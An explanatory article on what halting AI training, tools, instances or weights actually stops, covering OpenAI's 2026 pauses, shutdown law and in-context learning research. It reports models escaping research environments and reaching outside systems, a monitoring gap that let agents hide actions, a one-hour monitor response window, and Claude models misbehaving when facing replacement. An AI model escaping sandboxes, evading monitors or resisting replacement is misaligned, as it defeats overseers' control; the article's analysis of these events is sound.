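# Stopping an AI's training without stopping the AI, and what that does to its capability

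## What training changes and what running a trained network changes

During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its outputs. When the network is run, which is called inference, it turns an input into an output, and the numbers ordinarily stay the same. A developer can therefore stop training a network and keep running it, but it is less obvious whether the AI then stops becoming more capable.

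Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes on AI alignment, asked in *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (2023), "can an AI's improvement be shut down, without shutting down the AI?" He answered yes for the systems of the day. Developers find those systems through a long series of small tweaks, so they can stop the improvement by no longer tweaking. The remaining system behaves as a fixed function, perhaps with some randomness, and he thought such a function offers nothing earth-shaking. He suspected that improvement would be harder to separate from the AI in a much stronger mind.

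That answer conflates two claims. An untweaked network is a fixed function because people build networks that way. Whether a fixed function can do anything earth-shaking depends on how good the function is and what people connect it to, not on how training works.

### Weights, updates and checkpoints

A network consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, usually called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the answer to the next layer. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes a large language model as a composition of fixed nonlinear functions with linear maps, and uses θ for the parameters of the linear maps. Designers choose how the units are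 connected and which nonlinear functions they apply, while training produces θ.

To train, one needs a number that measures how wrong an output is, the loss. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w. The training data hold one example, an input of 2 with a correct output of 6, so the ideal weight is 3. Start at w = 1. The output is 2, and with squared error as the loss, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, which is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 5.76. Another update takes w to 2.28, the next to about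 2.57, and so on towards 3. (The learning rate matters. At 0.3 the first step would overshoot to 5.8 and the loss would climb to 31.36.)

If training stops after the first update, the weight stays at 1.8. Given an input of 2, the network then returns 3.6 however many times it runs, so its answer gets no closer to 6.

Training a language model applies the same rule to billions of weights. The backpropagation algorithm finds the gradient for all of them in one sweep from the output layer back towards the input. In pretraining, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text that came next. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the safety report. Later, fine-tuning takes its training signal from a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning takes it from rewards for good outputs. All of these stages change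 the weights, so they all count as training.

During training, the software periodically saves the current weights to disk as a checkpoint. A checkpoint is inert data, and loading it onto suitable chips reproduces the network as it was at that step. A developer can then resume training (for which the software usually saves some bookkeeping data with the weights), put the network into a product, or test it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a test as running a fixed set of scenarios at a checkpoint and recording the results without updating the weights. A frozen model is a checkpoint that people keep running but no longer update.

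### One request through a frozen model

Suppose a user types "Book me a flight to Oslo on Friday" into an assistant that runs on a frozen language model.

1. The software around the model, its harness, assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from earlier sessions, and the user's sentence. A small program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary that was already fixed before training began.
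2. The tokens pass through the network once, layer by layer. This is the forward computation, and it ends in a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Liu's notation the model is a function p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V), from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary V. Nothing computes a loss or a gradient at this point, and nothing writes to θ.
3. The software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the sequence. The longer sequence goes through the network again, another token comes out, and the loop repeats until the output contains a marker that ends the turn.
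4. Part of the output may be a structured tool call, here a search for Friday flights. A network cannot search anything by itself. The harness recognises the pattern, runs the search, appends the results to the context and calls the network again.
5. A second tool call makes the booking, and a last stretch of text tells the user about it.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same cycle in its own harness, with one phase that matters on long jobs. After each tool result, the harness checks whether the accumulated context has passed a size threshold and compacts it if it has.

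The computation also keeps some state. The serving software stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, called cached activations, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. These results depend only on the weights and the context, so deleting them slows the computation but does not change the output probabilities, apart from rounding.

At the end of the request, this is what has changed:

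| Item | State after the request | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Longer by the tool calls, the search results and the reply | Until the session ends or the harness trims it |
| Cached activations | New entries for the new tokens | Until the serving software discards them |
| Files and notes | Perhaps a new line, such as "prefers aisle seats" | Until someone or something edits the file |
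| Outside world | A reservation in the airline's database | Independent of the AI |
| Weights | Identical to the last digit | Until someone trains the model again |

The fourth row is easy to confuse with the first. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, using a flight booking as an example. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

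If the user returns next week and the harness puts the note about aisle seats into the new context, the assistant will probably look for an aisle seat. The function p_θ is the same as before and only its input differs, although to the user the assistant has learned something. Worked examples in the context can likewise make a frozen model better at a task, an effect known as in-context learning. A model can also answer the same context differently without any change to its weights, because step 3 involves a random draw. Anthropic recommends several trials per task for this reason.

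### Model, instance, harness and system

People say "the AI" for several different objects, and the answer to Benson-Tilsen's question depends on which one they mean.

A model is a network with its weights. Hugging Face describes it as taking in text, producing text, and stopping after it answers one prompt, with no memory between calls. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances from one set of weights, but a fact in one instance's context does not reach the others unless software copies it.

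The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the notes and calls the model again when there is more to do. Liu quotes a slogan from V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain, "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Usage of the term varies. Hugging Face prefers to reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, whereas *SIA* (2026) uses both words for everything in an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also uses one term for the whole layer, but excludes the weights, the training data and the environment the agent works on, such as the code it is editing. By that definition, the airline's database would be outside the harness, but the tool that writes to it would be part of the harness.

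A system is the model together with its harness, tools and stored memory. The safety report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Similarly, under recital 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a model is a component of an AI system and becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

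The distinction between model and harness is not always clear. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers now post-train models together with particular harnesses, so the weights can become adapted to one set of tools and prompts. Changing the harness afterwards may then lower performance as well as raise it.

### Capability belongs to more than the weights

"What can this model do?" has no single answer until one adds the conditions. Capability is what a system can do on a stated kind of task with a stated budget of time, computation, tools and context. It helps to write it as a function of several things:

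C(θ, h, b; T) = the share of tasks of kind T that weights θ, in harness h, complete within budget b

Freezing a model fixes θ but lets h and b vary. Suppose a frozen model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a certain kind of problem in one attempt. With the same weights and a budget of ten attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, if the attempts are independent. The user benefits only if they can tell which attempt succeeded.

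Changing the harness can matter as much. Gertler and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2 per cent) on SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of programming for phones, in one harness and six (12 per cent) in another, though they caution that the comparison did not control for computation. The same paper gives firmer evidence from 169 programming tasks with tight limits on context, where one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model.

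The widest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of about $26,000, in a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing. In a second harness, which preserved its reasoning state between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. The better run cost less, so heavier computation does not explain the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none.

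Every measurement of a model's capability involves some choice of prompt, tools and stopping point, so in practice there is hardly any score of the model on its own to treat as its true capability. Liu compares several models "alone" with the same models inside specialised harnesses for mathematics, but "alone" there means in the company's web interface at its strongest setting. By Liu's own definitions, a chat interface of that sort, with web search, code execution and memory, is already a harness.

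A frozen model is a fixed function from contexts to probabilities. Its weights already determine the distribution over next tokens for every context that fits into it, including contexts nobody has written yet. The capability of a system that runs on the model can still change, because people or the system's own software can change which contexts the model receives, how many times it runs and what happens to its output.

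Part of the gain from a better harness comes from drawing out abilities that were already in the weights, which developers call elicitation. A harness can also add information: a search engine supplies facts that the weights may not contain, and a file of notes can record the result of an experiment run after training ended. Knowing that an ability was in the weights all along is little reassurance to someone deciding whether a frozen model is safe to leave running, because an ability that nobody had elicited in January can still be in use by June.

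Benson-Tilsen's question divides into three. The first is what a given stop switches off, since developers can stop different things, from gradient updates to a whole training programme. The second is what can still improve once the weights are fixed, by which routes and by how much. The third is whether the clean separation between training and running, which holds for most networks in use today, would also hold for much stronger systems.

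## What each kind of stop switches off

A company that announces it has stopped an AI may have ended a training run, barred further training of a model, cut off its tools or internet access, ended its running instances, withdrawn the product, or deleted the weights. These six acts are mostly independent, and a company usually does only one or two of them. In the notation C(θ, h, b; T), stopping training keeps θ fixed, and only deleting the weights removes it. Cutting off tools changes h, and ending instances or withdrawing the product reduces the budget b to zero for some users, though not always for all of them.

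### Six stops and how to undo them

Engineers end a training run by halting the program that computes the updates. The company loses any training done since the last checkpoint, which is at most an hour's worth if the software saves one every hour. Older models keep working because their weights are stored in separate files. Engineers can resume from the last checkpoint a second or a year later, with all the saved training intact.

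Much of a reinforcement-learning run consists of running the model. The model attempts a task, often with tools, and then a program or another model scores the attempt. The software updates the weights only after that. A company that pauses reinforcement learning therefore also stops a good deal of tool use. If it takes away the tools instead, it stops any training that depends on them, because the model can no longer make the attempts it would learn from.

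Ending a run still allows anyone to start another from the same checkpoint, whereas a bar on further training prevents this as long as people obey it. Everyone may go on using the model, and the company can lift the bar by changing its rule. What the bar prevents depends heavily on its wording. Engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside them. This changes the network in use, so a sensible rule would count it as further training. Engineers can also train another model on the barred model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which carries part of the capability into a new network without changing the barred model's weights. A system that updates its own weights in use would break the bar just by running. Proposals for an industry-wide halt to training would have to settle these cases for every developer at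 once.

Cutting tools or internet access changes the harness but not the weights. The model still answers from its weights and its context, but it can no longer look up a flight or run a program. Facts that it fetched before the cut stay in its notes. Engineers can restore some or all of the access by changing a configuration. Removing web search from the list of tools doesn't cut internet access if the model can still execute code on a machine with a network connection, so engineers have to block access in the network as well as in the harness to cut it reliably.

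Ending an instance removes its context, unless the software has saved it, but does not undo what the instance has already done. A flight it booked stays booked, and a program it started on another computer may keep running. Other instances continue, and anyone with access to the weights can start new ones. If the software saved the transcript, a new instance given that transcript continues from the same point, with the same probabilities for the next token.

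OpenAI built a stop of this sort into the public version of its model Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. Users of ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may then have to review the action before the task continues. For customers whose own software uses the model through the application programming interface (API), the task ends.

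Withdrawing a product or an API takes the model away from outside users. The company can keep running the model internally and training it, and may use the same weights in a different product under another name. Restoring access requires enough chips to handle the traffic, but no training.

Deleting every copy of the weights is the only one of these acts that a company cannot undo. If it trained again, it would almost certainly get a different network, because training starts from random weights and many small details vary from run to run. Deleting every copy is hard, since there are copies on the servers that run the model for users, in backups, with cloud partners, and in compressed versions for cheaper chips. A checkpoint from the last day of training is usually nearly as capable as the final weights, so a company that kept one would lose very little by deleting the final file. Outsiders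 have no good way to confirm that no copy remains.

In July 2026 OpenAI deactivated a research prototype, one of the models involved in a security incident that month. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The weights presumably still exist, since OpenAI encrypted them, and whoever holds the key can decrypt them and run the prototype as before. If OpenAI destroyed the key and every unencrypted copy, the encryption would amount to deletion.

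### Stored weights and published weights

Suppose a company withdraws a model in March, ends every instance, and keeps the weights on a disk until October. When the company loads them again, the model computes the same function p_θ as before, so it has lost no knowledge or skill. Its knowledge is seven months further out of date, and the old instances' contexts are gone unless someone kept them. If the company has built a better harness in the meantime, the restarted system could be more capable than the one that stopped.

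A model's weights are easy to copy, which makes restarting the model easy but also makes publishing it permanent. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model offline on their own chips, train it further and pass it on.

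None of the six stops lets the publisher reach copies that people have already downloaded. It can take down its own download page, change the licence for later versions, and ask hosting companies to remove the model. These steps make the model harder to obtain, and few people own the hardware to run a network of that size at a useful speed. But existing copies remain as they were, and a flaw the publisher discovers later stays in every copy until its owner replaces it.

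Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument when he postponed the company's open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report of his post, his reason was that nobody can recall the weights once they are out. A company that serves a model only through an API can close access if it later finds a fault, but a company that publishes the weights can withhold the model only before release.

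### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026, both times after its models had got past the limits of their research environments and reached outside systems without authorisation. Training was only one of the things it stopped, although news reports mostly called these events pauses in training. OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing a product either time.

OpenAI said the July incident, in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, happened during an internal evaluation. Evaluations don't update a model's weights, so halting training alone would not have stopped the activity that went wrong. OpenAI's immediate response was a partial stop on inference, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute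 code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed workloads individually to decide which could resume.

In the same post, OpenAI announced the pause that made the headlines, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

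OpenAI placed a further restriction on Astra, which was then unreleased. It suspected that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk policy, so it paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Many of those workloads were still paused on 18 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause did not extend to customer-facing products, and OpenAI wrote that it "did not halt all research".

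OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. When it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs while preparing to release Astra to the public. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting software flaws, though the company planned to limit access to those abilities. Pausing the runs that would produce later versions could not make Astra less capable, because its weights already existed.

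The September pause was wider. OpenAI ended the training run in which the new incident had occurred, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company also paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. Evaluation and tool use belong on that list because, as the July incident had already shown, a model can act on outside systems even when no one is updating its weights. The wording did not cover less capable models or inference without tools.

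OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The article describes this as the second time in three months that OpenAI had halted development of its models. This overstates the summer pause, which covered one kind of training on certain models.

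OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to the use of models inside OpenAI, and that customers could still use the models already on sale, including Astra.

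OpenAI resumed training with internet access still barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Activity | After the July incident | From 20 September | From 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Two-week pause for the latest models intended for deployment; largest run on hold until 28 August | Paused for the most capable models; affected run ended | Resumed |
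| Evaluation | Smaller evaluations went on; Astra evaluations had to meet new controls | Paused for the most capable models | Resumed with internal inference |
| Tool-using inference inside OpenAI | Paused where runs could execute code or reach the internet, then restored case by case | Paused for the most capable models | Resumed, with internet access barred |
| Public products | Stayed in use | No withdrawal announced | Stayed in use |
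| Weights | Kept; one prototype deactivated and encrypted | Kept | Kept |

The September pause had at least one exception. Before the restart, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on breaking out of its restricted environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. This required the agents to run and use tools. If they ran on the most capable models, OpenAI had exempted them from the pause, presumably because it saw no better way to test the repairs. If they ran on weaker models, the test may have understated what the paused models could do once restarted.

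OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October. For 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. Such a restart needs no new data centre or product launch, so outsiders have little to notice. A public promise to pause is therefore hard to check unless someone outside the company can see what its clusters are doing.

Over the summer OpenAI also set up a standing procedure for stopping a single run or evaluation. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. An agent could keep going for up to an hour after the system detects a problem, or longer if the monitors miss it. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, which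 both evaluate AI safety, had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic paused some of its training the same summer, according to Fortune (2026). Like OpenAI's pauses, this was partial, voluntary and limited to one company.

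### Products that stop while their models survive

OpenAI stopped behind-the-scenes work on models but left its products running. The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after its 2026 launch did the reverse, interrupting a product but leaving the model's weights on disk. Returning it to service therefore required a decision about access but no new training.

Retirement does the same thing more slowly. AI companies regularly withdraw old models, mainly because keeping each one available takes chips and staff. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retirement and recording any preferences it expressed about future models.

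Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping the weights of old models. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The company also thought that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. In test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. If a model's behaviour depends on whether its context describes replacement as final, keeping the weights, and being able to tell the model so truthfully, may make a shutdown safer.

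Preserving a model's weights also creates a risk, because a thief could steal them or a later management could run the model again. This matters little for a model that Anthropic retired because it was old and expensive to serve, since a newer model would probably be more useful to the thief. It would matter much more for a model that a company had stopped because it was dangerous, and a promise to preserve all released models covers both kinds. Anthropic can still keep its promise under strict security, because it promised only to preserve the weights, not to keep them easily accessible.

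### What the law can order a company to stop

California came close to writing several of these stops into law. SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as the cessation of operation of three things:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

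The definition lists training and operation separately, so a developer who halted training but kept serving the model would not have carried out a full shutdown. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with up to a set amount of computation, and copies combined with other software, so a model placed in a new harness would still have been covered. The developer would have had to build the capability for a prompt full shutdown before it started training the model. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for the machines their customers used to train or run such models.

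The bill did not require deletion as part of a full shutdown, so a developer could have complied while keeping all its weights on disk, ready to load again. The words "controlled by a developer" also excluded copies of published weights on other people's machines. This was realistic, because no developer could have promised to shut those copies down, but it meant that the shutdown requirement would not have covered most copies of a published model.

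The EU Artificial Intelligence Act instead distinguishes between models and systems. For general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. Under Article 101, a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems that present a risk, Article 79 lets national authorities require correction, withdrawal or recall. A regulator could have one chatbot taken off the market while the model inside it stayed available to other companies.

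The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider could recall a model behind an API by closing the API to customers in the EU, but it could not recall published weights. Article 93 does not list an order to stop training. The Commission might try to stop a training run through its power to request measures against risk, but the specific powers in the article concern the market, and a provider that had withdrawn a model from the EU could still run and train it elsewhere.

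As of October 2026, neither of these texts requires a frontier developer to be able to shut down both training and operation. SB 1047 never became law, and Article 93 lets a regulator ask for certain stops but doesn't require the developer to prepare for them. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it has no full-shutdown requirement like the one in SB 1047.

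Article 14 of the EU Act requires a stop button for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to sort job applications, so that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, so this one does not yet apply. When it does, it will cover the operation of particular systems, not the training of the models inside them. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, which appears in material from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, is still a proposal.

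## How a network with fixed weights learns from its context

If training stops but the weights are not deleted, someone can still run the network, and it can still learn. Training can produce a network whose ordinary computation amounts to a learning procedure. The weights encode this procedure, and the network applies it to whatever is in the context. The network holds what it learns in its activations, the temporary values that its units compute from the input.

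### Learning by trial and error with frozen weights

The clearest demonstration predates today's language models. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which pass a set of activations from each step to the next. They called their method deep meta-reinforcement learning because one reinforcement-learning procedure trains the network to carry out another.

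The simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. Each lever has its own probability of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. At the start of an episode, the software draws two new probabilities, clears the network's activations and allows 100 pulls. Before each pull, the network receives its last action, the resulting reward and the pull number. Always pulling the left lever does no better than chance over many episodes, because the better lever is on the right half the time. To earn more, a network has to try both levers, keep track of the results and shift towards the better one. Over 20,000 training episodes, the updates moved the weights towards values that produce this behaviour.

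Wang and colleagues then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero, and ran 300 new episodes. The networks still learned which lever was better in each episode. They lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show the method's typical performance. Without the reward in its input, a network performed at chance, because the reward could no longer affect its choices by changing its weights.

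A harder version had eleven levers and only five pulls. One lever paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid a small amount that identified the best lever. For example, a payment of 0.2 meant that lever 2 paid 5. Pulling the eleventh lever first earns 0.55 on average, and the four remaining pulls then earn 5 each, for a total of 20.55. Trying the other levers one by one, and staying with the best one if it turns up, earns 11 on average. The trained networks pulled the eleventh lever first, giving up some immediate reward to find out which lever paid the most.

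In a further test, the payoffs drifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the networks' choices and found that the fast episodes required a higher learning rate. The learning in the activations therefore had its own effective rate, which changed with the task, while the learning rate for the weights stayed at zero.

The last of these experiments copied Harry Harlow's classic study of monkeys. In each episode, two unfamiliar pictures appeared on a screen repeatedly, and choosing one of them always brought a reward. The first choice had to be a guess. From the second trial on, a successful network always chose the rewarded picture, even when the pictures had been held back from training. The rewarded picture was picked arbitrarily for each episode, so the weights could not have contained the answer. With the best settings and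 the better of two architectures, 43 per cent of training runs reached the top score.

How well the networks learned a task depended on their training. Networks trained on levers with linked probabilities, where a good left lever meant a bad right one, did better on linked levers than networks trained on independent levers, and worse on independent ones. Some of this ability transferred, for instance from easy versions of the linked task to hard ones. But a frozen network of this kind learns quickly only in situations that resemble its training, so stopping the training also fixes the range of situations in which it can learn quickly.

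### Few-shot learning and induction heads

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network in which the computation at each token can draw on every earlier token in the context. The context takes the place of the activations that a recurrent network passes along. OpenAI's GPT-3 made learning from context widely known in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives its scores with no worked examples in the context, with one, and with several, using the same weights each time. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 on a scale that measures overlap with the correct answer.

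The seven-point gain on TriviaQA is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. Each worked example is another question with its answer, and it seldom contains the fact needed to answer the next question. Much of the gain probably came from elicitation, because the examples showed the model what sort of answer was expected. In the Harlow task, by contrast, the context supplied information that the weights did not contain.

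One way that transformers pick up new information from their context is understood in some detail. Transformers move information between tokens with attention heads. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token up to that point. It compares the query with every key and adds up the values, counting those with the best-matching keys most. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, if a document mentions the invented "Zelkar Institute" and later has the word "Zelkar" again, these heads make the model more likely to predict "Institute" next.

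1. A head in an early layer copies into each token some information about the token before it. The word "Institute" now carries a mark that "Zelkar" came just before.
2. At the second "Zelkar", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that carry this mark. It finds "Institute".
3. The later head, called the induction head, raises the probability of "Institute" as the next token.

The weights contain the rule "if A was followed by B, expect B after A", but no fact about Zelkar. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

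Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed in a short period early on, and the models' ability to learn from context improved sharply at the same time. They measured this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. When they altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the in-context learning. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and they only hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

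Later experiments support part of that hypothesis. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model of 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. On tasks taught by a few worked examples, however, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes most of the in-context learning to different heads, called function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. The two findings are compatible because continuing a sequence and following a demonstration are different tasks. Induction heads seem to be one of several mechanisms of in-context learning.

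### Gradient descent without a change of weights

Attention can also imitate training. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single layer of simplified, linear attention can make the same prediction as a model trained for one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context.

Take two examples, an input of 1 with the output 2 and an input of 2 with the output 4. The task is to predict the output for an input of 3. First train a one-weight model, prediction = w × input, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. As the loss, use half the squared error, summed over both examples. (Von Oswald and colleagues average it, which only rescales the learning rate.)

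gradient = (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1

prediction = 1 × 3 = 3

Now leave all weights alone and let attention do the work. The key of each example is its input, the value is its output, and the query is 3. Linear attention multiplies each key by the query, multiplies the result by the value, and adds up:

prediction = 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

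The two calculations multiply the same quantities in a different order. Gradient descent first multiplies each example's input by its output, which yields a new weight, and then applies that weight to the query. Attention multiplies the query by the inputs first, so it never computes a new weight.

The correct answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. A second attention layer can take another step. In the construction, the first layer also subtracts from each example's output the part that the implied weight already explains, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A second step of ordinary gradient descent would raise w to 1.5 and give the same prediction. A network with more layers can take more such steps in a single pass.

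Von Oswald and colleagues also trained one-layer linear attention networks on random regression problems to see whether training leads to such a layer. The resulting weights matched the construction, apart from harmless differences of scale. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. All of these networks were small and were tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) adds that real transformers pass their attention scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into proportions, and that linear attention leaves out this step. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of what happens in full transformers.

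Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the linear assumption and asked a more general question: which change of weights would have the same effect as a given context? In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a small feed-forward network, whose first step is to multiply it by a matrix of weights W. Write a for the attention output when the model sees only the query, and a_C for the output when it also sees the context. The model with the context computes W × a_C. It would get the same result without the context if W changed by

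ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. To use plain numbers in place of matrices, suppose W is 2 and the context raises the attention output from 1 to 1.5. The result is 2 × 1.5 = 3, and a model with no context and a weight of 3 would also compute 3 × 1 = 3. For another query, the same context might raise the attention output from 4 to 5. The result is then 2 × 5 = 10, and the equivalent weight is 10 / 4 = 2.5. The equivalent change in weights therefore depends on the query, so in general no single set of new weights reproduces the effect of a context exactly.

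This change is a mathematical description of the context's effect, and no computer calculates it while the model runs. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the description on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. But the equation also holds for a network with random weights and for a context of nonsense, so it is limited evidence of learning. A comparison with real fine-tuning on the same examples is better evidence. Both methods reduced the error at a similar pace, and the weight changes implied by the context were in similar directions to those made by fine-tuning. However, that comparison also used linear regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics to more realistic transformers and leaves models trained on language for later work.

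The equation implies that whoever controls the context of a frozen model can get outputs from it that would otherwise require changing its weights. A rule that stops training by forbidding weight updates therefore restricts where a change is stored and how long it lasts, but puts much less of a limit on what the model can do while the context is in place.

Researchers dispute whether language models run something like gradient descent on the examples they are given. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that a transformer with suitable weights can do this, but doubt that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights. In a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B (2023), von Oswald's construction would require some weight matrices to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices have a much smaller share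 of zeros.

Their second argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning more than it affects gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so shuffling them doesn't change the result. Shuffling the examples in LLaMA's context changed its output, and by more than shuffling changed the results of fine-tuning methods that take examples one at a time.

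Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples it would otherwise have seen in its context. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model sorted news articles by topic with 42 per cent accuracy. Reaching 69 per cent took 512 examples, though the model could roughly match that accuracy with far fewer examples in its context. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model often recognises a familiar task from the examples and uses what it learned in pretraining.

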